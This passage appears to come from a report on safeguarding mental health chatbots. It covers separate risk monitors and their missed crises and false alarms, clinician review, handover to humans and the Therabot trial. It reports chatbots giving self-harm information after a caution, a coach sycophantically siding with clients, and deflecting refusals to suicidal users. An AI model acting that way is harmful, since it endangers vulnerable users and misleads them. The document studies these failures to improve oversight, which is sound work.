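The tools also improved agreement with the therapist at individual turns. The researchers took four replies from a model at each turn and checked whether at least one made a move that most of the psychologists had seen in the therapist's actual reply. This happened 55% of the time without the tools and 63% with them. When a move counted if even one psychologist had seen it, the figures were 66% and 73%. Single replies, which are what a user gets, matched less often.

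The experiment doesn't establish why the tools worked better, but the way models generate text suggests some reasons. A list in the system prompt is one instruction among many, and the model can reply without ever using it. With the tools, it has to choose a move first. Once the words "skill building" appear just before the reply, the model is more likely to teach a skill, just as an early guess about perfectionism makes more talk of perfectionism likely. Companies also train current models heavily to use tools, so a tool call may influence the reply more than a paragraph of advice does. A further test could drop the tools and require the model to write down its chosen move before it replies. If that worked equally well, the forced choice would be the important part.

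The tools helped less when models led their own sessions, where improvement would matter most to users. They reduced questioning only from 46.0% of turns to 43.2% and raised skill building from 0.3% to 1.9%. The tools narrowed the overall gap in these sessions by about a sixth, from 5.8 points to 4.8, according to a rough calculation from the paper's averages.

Even if models behave more like human therapists, clients may not benefit. Baldo and colleagues describe what models do but did not measure whether anyone got better, and they warn that matching the human pattern does not show that a model is competent or safe. All eight authors are affiliated with Sword Health, a health company, so a replication by an independent group would be useful.

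### When clinicians disagree about the right reply

Prompt revision depends on clinicians being able to say what the model should have written, but they often can't agree. The five psychologists in *Move by Move* had the same manual and training, and they only had to label what a therapist was doing in a given turn. Their average agreement was 0.627, where 1 would be perfect. They agreed fairly well about questions (0.71) but poorly about challenges (0.34) and support for change (0.19).

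This is agreement about labels, and choosing the best next reply is presumably harder. Baldo and colleagues cite research by Jafari and colleagues in which expert clinicians disagreed about what counts as an appropriate response. Scholich and colleagues describe an example in which Replika told the client that he or she seemed to have symptoms of social anxiety. Half of the therapists liked this wording because it described symptoms and made them seem normal, while the other half took it as a diagnosis after two messages. Clinicians also disagree about empathy. The professionals who reviewed CRBot praised it for acknowledging people's feelings, while those who worked with Iftikhar and colleagues called such phrases unethical.

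A team that changes its prompt after every complaint may therefore keep reversing its own changes. For example, one reviewer might have the words "social anxiety" removed, and a month later another might ask why the chatbot is so vague. It would be better to record several acceptable replies to a difficult message, and to revise first where reviewers agree that a reply was bad. A good place to start is the reply to the woman who thought she was a burden, which all three psychologists condemned.

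Misreadings are usually easier to identify than problems of style, because the client knows what he or she meant. Five psychologists who know that Ines hasn't started her essay might each ask her a different question, but none would praise her for what she has written.

### The case for prompting

Most of these models are old, which is a fair objection to using the results as evidence against prompting. Iftikhar and colleagues finished in 2024, Scholich and colleagues collected their replies that May, and the newest model that Moore and colleagues tested was GPT-4o. A current model might well tell the client who believes they are dead that they are alive. Baldo and colleagues tested models from 2026 but left crises and safety out of their analysis, so their results can't show whether newer models handle such cases better.

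Some of the prompts were also limited, and Scholich and colleagues used none. Moore and colleagues based theirs on guidelines, without rounds of testing and revision, and much of it concerns matters such as housing, medication and hospital care that have little to do with answering a message. *Move by Move* showed that a list of definitions has little effect, but a clinician would more likely write a rule about when to act, such as "Once the client has agreed to work on a situation, begin an exercise." Tools are not really an alternative to good instructions either, since clinicians also helped to write the tools' descriptions and could revise them in the same way.

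Human therapists also make mistakes. The 16 therapists each answered half of the ten messages, so their 7% failure rate means about six poor replies in 80. The experienced clinicians who pressed a betrayed wife to examine her thoughts were also following instructions. An imperfect chatbot may still be the better choice for someone who would otherwise talk to no one, although none of these studies measured that.

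These are good reasons to keep revising and to distrust any claim that models will always fail in these ways, but they don't make the prompt a sufficient safeguard. A fault in a prompt can affect everyone who uses the product until somebody notices it, whereas a therapist's blind spot affects only that therapist's clients. The peer counsellor could steer the model back because of their training, which Ines doesn't have.

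## Detecting danger during a conversation and handing over to a person

A system prompt can instruct a model to watch for danger, but the same model also has to choose a technique, keep to its limits and write the reply. Some mental health products therefore run a separate model, a monitor, whose only task is to judge whether the user may be at risk.

### How the monitor works

Each message goes to both models at once. One writes a reply while the monitor assigns a risk level, which the software uses to decide what happens next. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* describes three levels: people likely to be in a suicidal crisis within hours, people at enough risk for the system to alert a clinician or a supporter from their safety plan, and people who need no extra action.

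Signs of moderate risk often lead to a check-in. When a client describes conflict with a partner, Grow Therapy's coach may ask whether they feel safe at home, according to Scult and colleagues. For more serious signs, the software pauses the conversation and alerts the therapist. Models are least reliable at moderate risk. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of studies of older models, found that they agreed adequately with clinicians when risk was very low or very high, but both overestimated and underestimated it in between. In one of those studies, GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran it assessed, regardless of how acute the risk was.

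Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, uses a two-step monitor. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Simulations* that a fast classifier flags anything that might suggest suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model then checks what it flagged. If the model confirms the risk, a banner with crisis contacts appears, but the conversation can continue. The software also monitors Ash's replies more strictly for up to five turns.

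### Why the monitor is separate, and what it needs to read

A model that recognises danger when asked to look for it can still miss it when writing a reply. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, give an example in which a user has drafted a farewell letter and wants a checklist of what else to do before they are "gone". GPT-4o mini took this to be about leaving a job, and suggested handing over projects and returning the company laptop. But when given a list of crisis categories and asked only to classify the message, the same model chose suicidal ideation. Separating detection from replying can therefore help even if the same model does both, although two different models are less likely to miss the same signs.

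A list of keywords would probably have missed the farewell letter too, because the message doesn't mention suicide or death. People also use slang such as "unalive", and new terms appear faster than anyone can list them. Keywords also cause false alarms, because people often use words such as "dead" figuratively.

A model that interprets each message correctly can still miss danger if it reads messages one at a time. An Ash user once explained a private code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and colours for how close the user was to acting. Later the user wrote only in the code. The monitor didn't trigger, but the model writing the replies recognised the code and offered crisis contacts.

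The monitor also needs the replying model's questions, because a bare "yes" could answer "Did you sleep?" or "Are you thinking of killing yourself?" However, reading the whole conversation exposes it to the replying model's mistakes. If the replying model has spent ten messages discussing a job change, the monitor may also take "before I'm gone" to be about the job. Ash's monitor avoids this by working without the replies, but it loses some context. A compromise would be to include the questions but instruct the monitor to judge the user's words independently of the replying model's explanations.

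### How models reply to people in crisis

The monitor matters most when the replying model handles a crisis badly. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 2,044 messages from public mental health datasets. About 40% of the messages suggested a crisis. Five models answered each message three times, without a system prompt. An LLM judge scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria from a team that included psychologists and people who had experienced mental health problems.

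The table shows the percentage of replies that received the lowest score.

| Model | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 6.4 | 17.5 |

Many of Grok's harmful replies opened with a caution but still gave the dangerous information. GPT-4o mini was seldom harmful, but 27% of its replies to suicidal messages got middling scores. It often replied that it couldn't help and suggested a professional.

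These results apply to models without a mental health prompt, several of which were small, inexpensive versions. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was also one of the models tested. Its scores were within one point of the human experts' scores 84% of the time, while two experts' scores were that close to each other 95% of the time.

The experts also disagreed about what counts as a crisis. When one labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it "no crisis" about half the time. Clinicians therefore have to decide which messages their product should treat as a crisis, because a more accurate monitor can't settle this disagreement.

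A good response also requires more than recognising danger. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested VERA-MH, a benchmark that scores whether a chatbot notices possible suicide risk, asks about it directly and guides the person to human help. They simulated 90 conversations between users at different levels of risk and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. According to an LLM judge, the chatbot failed in half of the conversations to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

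Three clinicians also rated each conversation. Their chance-corrected agreement with one another was 0.77, and the judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. But the four models used as judges caught only 77% to 85% of the failures that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful. A team that relied on such a judge to approve a chatbot could miss roughly one serious failure in five. The clinicians also found the simulated users' way of communicating only somewhat realistic. All ten researchers are affiliated with Spring Health, the mental health company behind the benchmark.

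### Missed danger and false alarms

A monitor can miss danger or raise a false alarm, and as with LLM judges, it's better to count the two errors separately. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does this for a crisis filter made by the health company Verily and for two general content filters. The tests used 1,800 simulated messages produced by Verily and 794 from an NVIDIA dataset. Clinicians judged that half the messages in each set showed a crisis.

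| Filter | Crises missed, Verily messages | False alarms, Verily messages | Crises missed, NVIDIA messages | False alarms, NVIDIA messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | 58.1% | 0.1% | 11.8% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 24.1% | 24.4% | 9.3% | 11.3% |

Verily's filter caught nearly all the crises in both sets, but its false alarm rate was about 18 times higher on the NVIDIA messages than on Verily's own, probably because the harmless messages in Verily's set were easy to recognise. They were about things like appointments, insurance and laboratory results, while about 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger explicitly. A therapy chatbot has the harder task of distinguishing people in danger from people who are only very unhappy. The general filters also weren't designed for some of Verily's crisis categories, such as neglect, so the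 comparison partly reflects differences in what the filters were built to detect.

These are also error rates for single messages. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 0.8% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, about 6% of harmless conversations with eight user messages will trigger at least one false alarm. A buyer should therefore ask whether a supplier's error rate is per message or per conversation.

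Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash's monitor on 20,000 real conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December. An LLM judge read each one four times to look for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the monitor had not, and confirmed 80 missed cases. The monitor had caught 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. Even if all 456 were real cases, the monitor missed about 15% of the cases the audit found.

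In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the replying model had still given the user crisis contacts. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. This is good evidence for training the replying model to recognise danger too, so that there are two chances to catch it. But most of the researchers work for Slingshot, and the conversations came only from users who had agreed to share their data.

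*InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of chatbots for caregivers, reported much worse results. Four models detected an average of 37% of explicit crisis statements and 14% of indirect ones. These percentages are very uncertain because the test used only 17 scenarios and provisional scores from an LLM judge. The paper concludes that products need fixed rules that send certain messages straight to a crisis response. Such rules are useful for explicit statements like "I want to die", where a product shouldn't depend on a model's judgement, but they can't replace a monitor that recognises indirect language.

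### Why most alerts can be false

Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts, because few conversations contain real danger. Suppose a service holds 10,000 conversations and 100 of them contain real danger. Its monitor detects 90% of these and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. It would then produce 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones.

The monitor flags 90 of the 100 conversations that involve danger and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of its 585 alerts, about 15%, are correct.

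In general, if p is the share of conversations with real danger, d the share of those that the monitor detects, and f its false alarm rate among the rest, the share of alerts that are real is:

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table shows what happens when the monitor improves in different ways.

| Danger detected | False alarm rate | Real alerts | Missed cases | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
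|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 99% | 5% | 99 | 1 | 495 | 17% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 10 | 99 | 48% |

Better detection catches nine more people in danger but hardly changes the proportion of alerts that are false. To lower that proportion, the team has to make the monitor flag fewer safe conversations. The proportion also depends on who uses the service. If 5% of conversations contained danger, about half of the original monitor's alerts would be correct.

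The assumed rate of 1% is realistic for at least one service. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations, without knowing which ones the software had flagged, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The audit's judge had flagged those six and five others, so 55% of its flags were correct. Nelson and colleagues calculated the same measure for Verily's filter, assuming that 1% of messages showed a crisis. Based on Verily's own data, 56% of alerts would be real, compared with only 7% based on the NVIDIA data.

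An alert that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the worked example, a flagged conversation is about 15 times as likely to contain danger as one picked at random, and only about one in 940 unflagged conversations contains danger. An alert is therefore a good reason for a person to review the conversation, but not a good reason to call the police before that review.

### The cost to clinicians and users

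If a clinician needs ten minutes to read a flagged conversation and decide what to do, reviewing the 585 alerts takes nearly 98 hours, more than 80 of them spent on false alarms. A service with 1,100 conversations a day would have about 64 alerts a day, roughly ten of them real. Clinicians who keep finding false alarms may read less carefully and dismiss a real alert, a problem known as alert fatigue.

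Slingshot's audit had a similar problem. In September, clinicians reviewed every conversation that the monitor had missed and the judge had flagged in at least one of its four readings. Of these 276 conversations, 45 (16%) were real cases. The clinicians couldn't sustain that workload, so in December they reviewed only missed conversations that the judge had flagged in at least three readings. Of these 68, 35 (51%) were real cases. Because the batches came from different months, the drop from 45 to 35 real cases doesn't show how many the stricter threshold missed.

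A second check, like the one in Ash's monitor, can reduce clinicians' workload without raising the threshold. Suppose a slower model reviews the 585 alerts and keeps 95% of the real ones but only 10% of the false ones. Clinicians would receive about 135 alerts, 63% of them real, but missed cases would rise from 10 to between 14 and 15. Someone has to decide whether the time saved justifies the additional missed cases.

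False alarms also affect users. At a 5% false alarm rate, someone who has 20 conversations without being in danger has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Grow Therapy's reviewers found that its alarms were unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, and the company adjusted the alarms. Someone who mentions a suicide attempt from ten years ago and then sees the conversation stop may not mention it again, which would make the monitor less useful when that person is in danger.

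The response should therefore depend on both how likely the danger is and how serious it would be. Showing a banner while the conversation continues does the user little harm if the alarm is false. Pausing the conversation is harder on someone who is merely sad, so it needs stronger evidence. A direct question such as "Are you having thoughts of ending your life?" can clear up an ambiguous message, but people don't always answer truthfully, as *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* points out.

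### What a handover needs

Suppose a user tells a chatbot at 2 a.m. on Sunday that she is thinking of killing herself. The monitor detects the danger, the software pauses the conversation, and an alert appears in her therapist's account. But the therapist is asleep and doesn't read it until Monday, so for more than a day nobody knows that the user needs help.

To prevent this, each alert needs a named person responsible for it. If a message goes to "the clinical team", each member may assume someone else will respond. The service also needs a response time for each level of risk, perhaps a few minutes for immediate danger and the next working day for a milder concern. If the named person doesn't acknowledge the alert in time, the software should pass it to the next person.

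The therapist can't be on call every night, so the service has to pay for cover or arrange it with a crisis service. If it can do neither, it should tell users before their first conversation that nobody will read alerts at night. Otherwise a user may wait for her therapist to call when she could be phoning a crisis line.

A user in danger also needs something to do while she waits for a person to respond. The VERA-MH rubric counts it as a serious failure if a chatbot doesn't encourage someone in immediate danger to be with another person. If the chatbot pauses the conversation and shows only a phone number, she is left alone. It would be better to keep open a short, fixed exchange that helps her call the crisis line, contact a friend and move away from anything she could use to hurt herself. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also argue that paywalls and usage limits should never cut off someone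 in crisis.

The service should ask for consent when users sign up, and explain what triggers an alert, who will read their messages and whether anyone might contact their family or the emergency services. Users can also name a person they would want the service to call. Consent is more complicated for children and for people whose condition affects their judgement, and the law may sometimes require action without consent.

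Location matters because crisis services are local. The models that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested commonly gave American helplines, although the researchers were working outside the United States. A number that doesn't work, or a line that has closed for the night, can make someone in distress feel even more alone. The app should therefore store the user's country, check their current location when danger arises, and take its numbers from a list that somebody keeps up to date. If an emergency team might have to visit, the app also needs an address, which the user may not want to give.

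The person who receives the alert needs to see the messages that triggered it, enough of the earlier conversation to understand them, and what the software has already told the user. The service should then record who responded, when, and what they decided. Otherwise, it can't verify its response times or tell whether the same false alarm keeps recurring.

Finally, somebody has to decide whether the model may resume. At Grow Therapy, the treating therapist decides. Ash's stricter monitoring ends after five turns or at the end of the session, which is simpler but happens whether or not the danger has passed. Keeping the chatbot off also has risks, because the user may turn to a general chatbot with no therapist involved. Scult and colleagues acknowledge this, though in their experience clients value a supervised tool with information about their situation. If the alarm was false, the service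 should tell the user so and invite her back.

### What happens after an alert

The evidence from these two services covers detection more fully than what happens afterwards. Scult and colleagues describe how alerts reach therapists, but not how quickly therapists respond, who covers nights or what happens to clients. Stamatis and colleagues checked whether users received crisis contacts, which doesn't show whether anyone called them. They say researchers still need to study how such interventions affect people's willingness to seek help.

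Whether a service gave crisis contacts is an imperfect measure because it leaves out how the user felt afterwards. In one of the three cases counted as failures in Ash's audit, the user had wanted to cut herself, and Ash talked with her without giving any contacts. She later wrote that she felt much better and that the urge had gone. One comment can't show that the conversation was safe, and contacts might still have helped her the next time.

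A better evaluation would follow people for days or weeks after an alert. It would record how long they waited, whether they spoke to anyone, whether they harmed themselves and whether they returned to the service. It would also include people flagged by mistake, since some may have stopped using the service or talking openly.

### Why an ordinary misreading raises no alarm

Ines, the imaginary student who hasn't started her essay, could spend a whole session on the wrong problem. Even a monitor that works perfectly wouldn't flag it, because none of her messages suggests suicide, self-harm or violence.

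Such sessions could be far more common than dangerous ones. If a model misreads 5% of messages and nobody corrects the mistakes, as assumed earlier, about 3,400 of 10,000 eight-turn conversations would contain at least one misreading, compared with 100 that contain real danger. A service could detect all 100 and still give thousands of people help with the wrong problem.

The monitor can also miss danger when the model misunderstands the user. A user who has begun to hint at how bad things are may give up if the model keeps returning to her study habits, and never write the message that would have triggered an alert. The monitor can only assess what people have written, so finding these conversations requires someone to check whether the model understood the person, even when nothing in the transcript looks dangerous.

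## Clinician review of every message, flagged conversations or a sample

A clinician's options for correcting a chatbot's misreading of someone depend largely on when they read the conversation. Suppose Ines, the imaginary student who hasn't started her essay, spends Monday evening with a chatbot that wrongly treats her as a perfectionist. A clinician who approved each reply could stop the first mistaken one. Someone who read the transcript on Tuesday could only write to her or correct the app's notes about her. A team that reads a small sample would probably never see Ines's conversation, but might find the same mistake in another one and change the prompt for everyone.

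| Form of review | What the clinician sees | When | What the clinician can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply, before sending | The draft reply and the conversation so far | While the user waits | The reply |
| Every reply, after sending | The conversation as it happened | Minutes to days later | What happens to that user next |
| Flagged conversations | Conversations that software picked out | Usually days later | That user's care, and the system |
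| Random sample | Mostly ordinary conversations | Usually days later | Mainly the system |
| One user over time | A series of conversations | Every few weeks | That user's care, and the system if the problem recurs |

### Staff checks in the Therabot trial

Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College began developing in 2019. The psychiatrist Michael Heinz, the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and their colleagues published a randomised trial of it in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

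Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, while concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. However, people on the waiting list improved too. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a blog post about the trial paper, scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group after four weeks, and by 7.9 and 4.2 after eight. For anxiety and weight concerns, the groups differed by slightly more than 0.8 standard deviations at four weeks. Researchers usually call this a large effect, but the confidence intervals were wide, with lower bounds of about 0.3 or 0.4 and upper bounds of about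 1.3 or 1.4.

Accounts conflict on when staff checked Therabot's replies. According to *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, a person reviewed every message before Therabot sent it. The Mental Elf describes trained staff who checked replies after users had received them, and contacted a user if a reply was inappropriate. The second account fits the rest of the trial better. Some participants wrote to Therabot about insomnia in the middle of the night, and staff would have had to be awake to approve each reply. Staff also contacted participants 13 times to correct something Therabot had told them, which they wouldn't have needed to do if they had stopped those replies from being sent.

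Staff also intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. The inappropriate replies included medical advice, according to a brief from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the Dartmouth centre that developed Therabot. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 altogether, according to the same brief. If Therabot answered every message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000.

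Such a low rate could mean that Therabot made few mistakes, but staff may also have missed some or decided that others weren't worth correcting. For instance, when CRBot called a user's embarrassment "tough", the reply was neither dangerous nor medical advice, so a reviewer looking for those things would probably have let it through. We therefore can't infer from the 13 corrections how often Therabot misread people.

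The trial also can't show what the supervision added, because everyone who had Therabot also had staff checking its replies, and people on the waiting list had neither. The 28 interventions reached at most 28 of the 106 users, so they probably don't explain most of the average improvement, though they may have mattered a great deal to the people concerned. If participants knew that staff were reading, they could also have felt safer, or more guarded about what they wrote.

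John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, pointed out that the trial leaves open whether ChatGPT or even a game of Tetris would have helped as much. Jacobson called the waiting list a reasonable comparison because most people with mental health conditions are not in treatment, though he hoped to compare Therabot with human therapists later. Neither comparison would isolate the effect of supervision, which would require some users to have Therabot without it.

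The researchers have not concluded from the result that Therabot can run without staff. Heinz told Digital Health Insights that no generative AI agent, including Therabot, was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health. In August 2026, Therabot was still available only in approved research studies, according to Valley News (2026).

### Clinicians as raters

Clinicians can also review transcripts purely to measure quality. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) tested software that the company Limbic adds to general models to guide their clinical reasoning. In the trial, 227 people had live, unscripted sessions with a general model, with the same model plus Limbic's software, or with a licensed CBT therapist. Then 22 clinicians, who didn't know who or what had led each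 session, rated the anonymised transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of how competently someone delivers CBT.

Models with Limbic's software scored 43% higher on average than the general models, and also outscored the human therapists. Users' own ratings of the software and the therapists did not differ significantly. Limbic's summary of the study doesn't mention a clinician supervising the sessions live. If none did, the software achieved these results without anyone correcting its replies, which challenges the idea that quality depends on a clinician watching.

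But a rater who reads only the transcript has no more information about the client than the model had. If Ines never mentions that her page is blank, the rater might give a high score to a skilful conversation about perfectionism. Her own rating might not reveal the mistake either, because she could leave feeling understood. To detect it, the researchers would have to ask her what the problem was and compare her answer with the transcript.

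Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in ordinary life. Among those with the most exposure to the added software, 52% recovered over about ten weeks, compared with 33% of those with less. But nobody assigned exposure at random. The software is mostly active during structured therapeutic sessions, so people with more exposure may simply have been more willing or able to do the exercises. Some of these users were also seeing a human therapist through NHS Talking Therapies, a British public service, so their recovery can't show how well the app would work alone.

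### The case against reading everything

Grow Therapy's AI coach held about 35,000 conversations a month. We again assume that a clinician needs five minutes to read one and that a full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month.

35,000 × 5 minutes = 2,917 hours
2,917 ÷ 160 = 18.2 reviewers

The company would need about 18 clinicians reading transcripts full-time, or about 36 if nobody can read them attentively for more than four hours a day.

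Scult and colleagues argue that even a company that could pay for this might end up with a less safe service. They cite research on vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events. In one study, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of these as time went on. According to Scult and colleagues, even highly motivated people struggle to stay attentive to rare events for more than about 30 minutes. A model's errors become rarer as it improves, which would make it harder for reviewers to keep noticing them.

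The Therabot figures give an idea of how rare errors might be. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each reply and one in 2,000 needed correcting, they would come across one about every 17 hours of reviewing, and could easily miss it if they were tired.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly, could add to the problem. A reviewer who has read 300 sensible replies will expect the next one to be sensible too. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on smart locks and flats, people checked an assistant's answers less once it had asked them good questions. However, those people were making everyday choices for themselves, and clinicians have professional reasons to be more careful.

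Scult and colleagues' argument is plausible, but they don't test it, and they don't report trying full review at Grow Therapy and finding that it failed. Conversations are also more varied than a dial, and a clinician can take breaks, reread a puzzling passage or ask a colleague about it. The audit of the chatbot Ash offers some support, since the clinicians couldn't keep up with the first month's workload, but it did not measure whether tired reviewers missed more.

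A service that reviews every message could measure whether its reviewers miss more as a shift goes on. Each week, it could add a few transcripts with known misreadings to the pile and count how many the reviewers find. If they find nine out of ten in the first half hour and five out of ten in the third hour, the service should shorten the shifts before it hires more people.

### When checking before sending is worth the wait

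A clinician who reviews every message before the user sees it can stop a sentence like "It's hard when your work never feels good enough." The user then never has to decide whether to agree with it, and the model never builds on it. A clinician who finds the sentence after the session can't change how that session went.

Checking every reply before the user sees it would be slow. If each check took two minutes, a conversation with eight replies would include 16 minutes of waiting. Even at one minute per reply, a service with 1,100 such conversations a day would need about 147 hours of checking a day, some of it in the middle of the night. That is roughly 50% more time than reading each conversation once at the end, because the reviewer has to look back at the earlier messages for each check.

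The reviewer could also make the same guess as the model. "I haven't got enough done" sounds like dissatisfaction to many people, and someone who has to approve 60 replies in an hour won't think about it for long. A reviewer who asks only whether the reply is kind and safe will approve it, so it would help to give reviewers a more specific question, such as "Has the client actually told us this?"

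A service could shorten the wait by holding for clinician review only the replies that set the focus of the session. In cognitive restructuring, that is usually the reply that identifies which thought to test. The software could show a clinician the model's formulation next to the client's words, and wait for approval before the model starts challenging anything. With one two-minute check per conversation, the same service would need about 37 hours of clinicians' time a day. It could also finish the exploration one day and start the exercise the next, which many people would find less frustrating than waiting mid-conversation.

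*Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* proposes a similar division of work. The model gathers and organises information and suggests possible formulations, while the therapist deals with ambiguity or contradiction and judges when the client's account is unreliable. The paper presents these roles as hypotheses for researchers to test. This division is difficult in practice because a person or software has to recognise the ambiguity before the therapist can deal with it.

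### How Grow Therapy connects its three layers

Grow Therapy, by contrast, lets conversations proceed without a clinician's approval. Scult and colleagues group its safeguards into three layers: preventive design before launch, real-time monitoring during conversations, and continuous evaluation afterwards. Findings from the third layer are meant to improve the other two.

When a new prompt does well enough with simulated clients, the company gives it to some real users while others keep the old one. It then compares the two on quality, safety and measures such as clients' progress towards their goals. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because both groups use the coach over the same period. An outside security firm also tries to make the coach break its rules, and the company's own tests include harmless conversations that should not set off an alarm.

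After launch, a language model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. It rated clients' language as more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, and clients as more motivated or ready to act by the end of 64.9%. There was no comparison group without a coach. People may also sound more hopeful because somebody has just told them they are right.

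In one of the company's mock conversations, a simulated client complains that a friend with bipolar disorder snaps at people and blames the illness. The coach calls the friendship unhealthy, suggests keeping away, and assures the client that self-protection is "the right call". The automated evaluator rated the coach's empathy good and the overall quality acceptable, but marked the conversation unacceptable on sycophancy, effectiveness and staying within the coach's role. If the company used only the overall rating to choose conversations for review, clinicians might never read one like this.

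Human reviewers found a similar fault in real conversations. The coach agreed with clients' accounts of other people when it should have helped clients consider their own part in a conflict. Reading many conversations makes this kind of fault easier to recognise. An early version of Therabot, which the Dartmouth team had trained on transcripts of therapy sessions, usually attributed the user's problems to a parent by the fifth message. Someone who read one of those conversations might have found this reasonable, but after ten it would have been obvious that the model was at fault.

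After the company relaxed its alarm thresholds for panic-like symptoms, a further evaluation found fewer unnecessary alarms and no loss in detecting real danger. Scult and colleagues don't say how many emergencies that evaluation included. If there were 20, for example, thresholds that miss 5% of emergencies would still have about a one in three chance of catching them all.

### The cost of a shorter memory

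The company traced part of the coach's sycophancy to the amount of earlier conversation in the context window. As the client's version of events accumulated there, the coach's replies increasingly took the client's side. The company therefore gave the model less of the earlier conversation. The coach's score for avoiding sycophancy then improved, though Scult and colleagues give no figure.

A shorter memory could make other mistakes more likely. If Ines types "No, I haven't written anything" in her second message and the software has dropped it by the tenth, the model may return to perfectionism, and Ines will have to correct it again or give up. A shorter memory can also hide a change in how someone writes. If Ines began with three long messages and now answers "ok" and "sure", a therapist would notice that she may have lost interest, but a model that can use only the last few messages can't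 compare these replies with her earlier messages.

The app could drop the model's replies but keep a short list of what the user has confirmed, as when restarting a conversation that has gone wrong. For Ines, the list might contain only "Has not started the essay" and "Feels sick when she opens the document". This would not remove her one-sided view of a quarrel with her sister, so it might prevent less sycophancy than deleting everything. The entries would have to distinguish what she knows from what she believes about other people.

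The company could test for these problems before shortening the memory. A simulated client could correct the model early on, talk about something else for a while, and then return to the subject. Another could mention in passing that her partner reads her phone, and many messages later ask for help writing to a friend about him. If the coach's later replies fail to reflect either detail, the improvement in its sycophancy score may not justify the shorter memory.

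### How many problems the flags miss

Human reviewers judged flagged conversations to be poor about four times as often as unflagged ones, so the automated scores help clinicians find problems. But Scult and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, so it's unclear how common the problems are. Reviewers might have found problems in 8% of flagged conversations and 2% of the others, or in 60% and 15%. The second pair would mean that thousands of people a month were having poor conversations.

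The example below uses the lower pair and assumes that the software flags 10% of a month's conversations. All three percentages are assumptions.

| | Conversations | Share with a problem | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,500 | 8% | 280 |
| Unflagged | 31,500 | 2% | 630 |
| Total | 35,000 | 2.6% | 910 |

If clinicians read every flagged conversation and no others, they will find at most 280 of the 910 problems, or 31%. The rest are in conversations the software did not flag. Each of those is less likely to contain a problem, but there are nine times as many of them.

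The result would be the same with rates of 60% and 15%. If q is the share of conversations that the software flags, and problems are k times as common among those as among the rest, the share of problems in the flagged group is:

qk / (qk + 1 − q)

If flagged conversations were four times as likely as unflagged ones to contain a problem, flagging 5% of conversations would catch 17% of the problems, and flagging 20% would catch half. That ratio would probably fall as the software flagged more, because it would already have flagged the worst conversations. Scult and colleagues write that flagging captures a substantial proportion of quality concerns. That may be true, but they don't report the share of conversations that the company flags, which is needed to check it.

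Flagging saves a lot of time. Reading the 3,500 flagged conversations would take about 292 hours, which is work for fewer than two full-time reviewers, while reading everything would require 18. The team could use some of that time to read a random sample of the rest, without which it couldn't estimate how many problems flagging misses. In 400 unflagged conversations, which would take about 33 hours to read, it would expect to find eight problems. It could then estimate that between about 1% and 4% of unflagged conversations have a problem, a wide range of roughly 300 to 1,200 a month.

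Grow Therapy includes a random sample in its reviews. Ideally, reviewers should not know which conversations the software flagged, because someone who expects a bad conversation is more likely to find fault with it. The clinicians who checked the 600 random Ash conversations did not know which ones had been flagged. Scult and colleagues don't report whether their reviewers knew, so reviewers' expectations may explain part of the fourfold difference.

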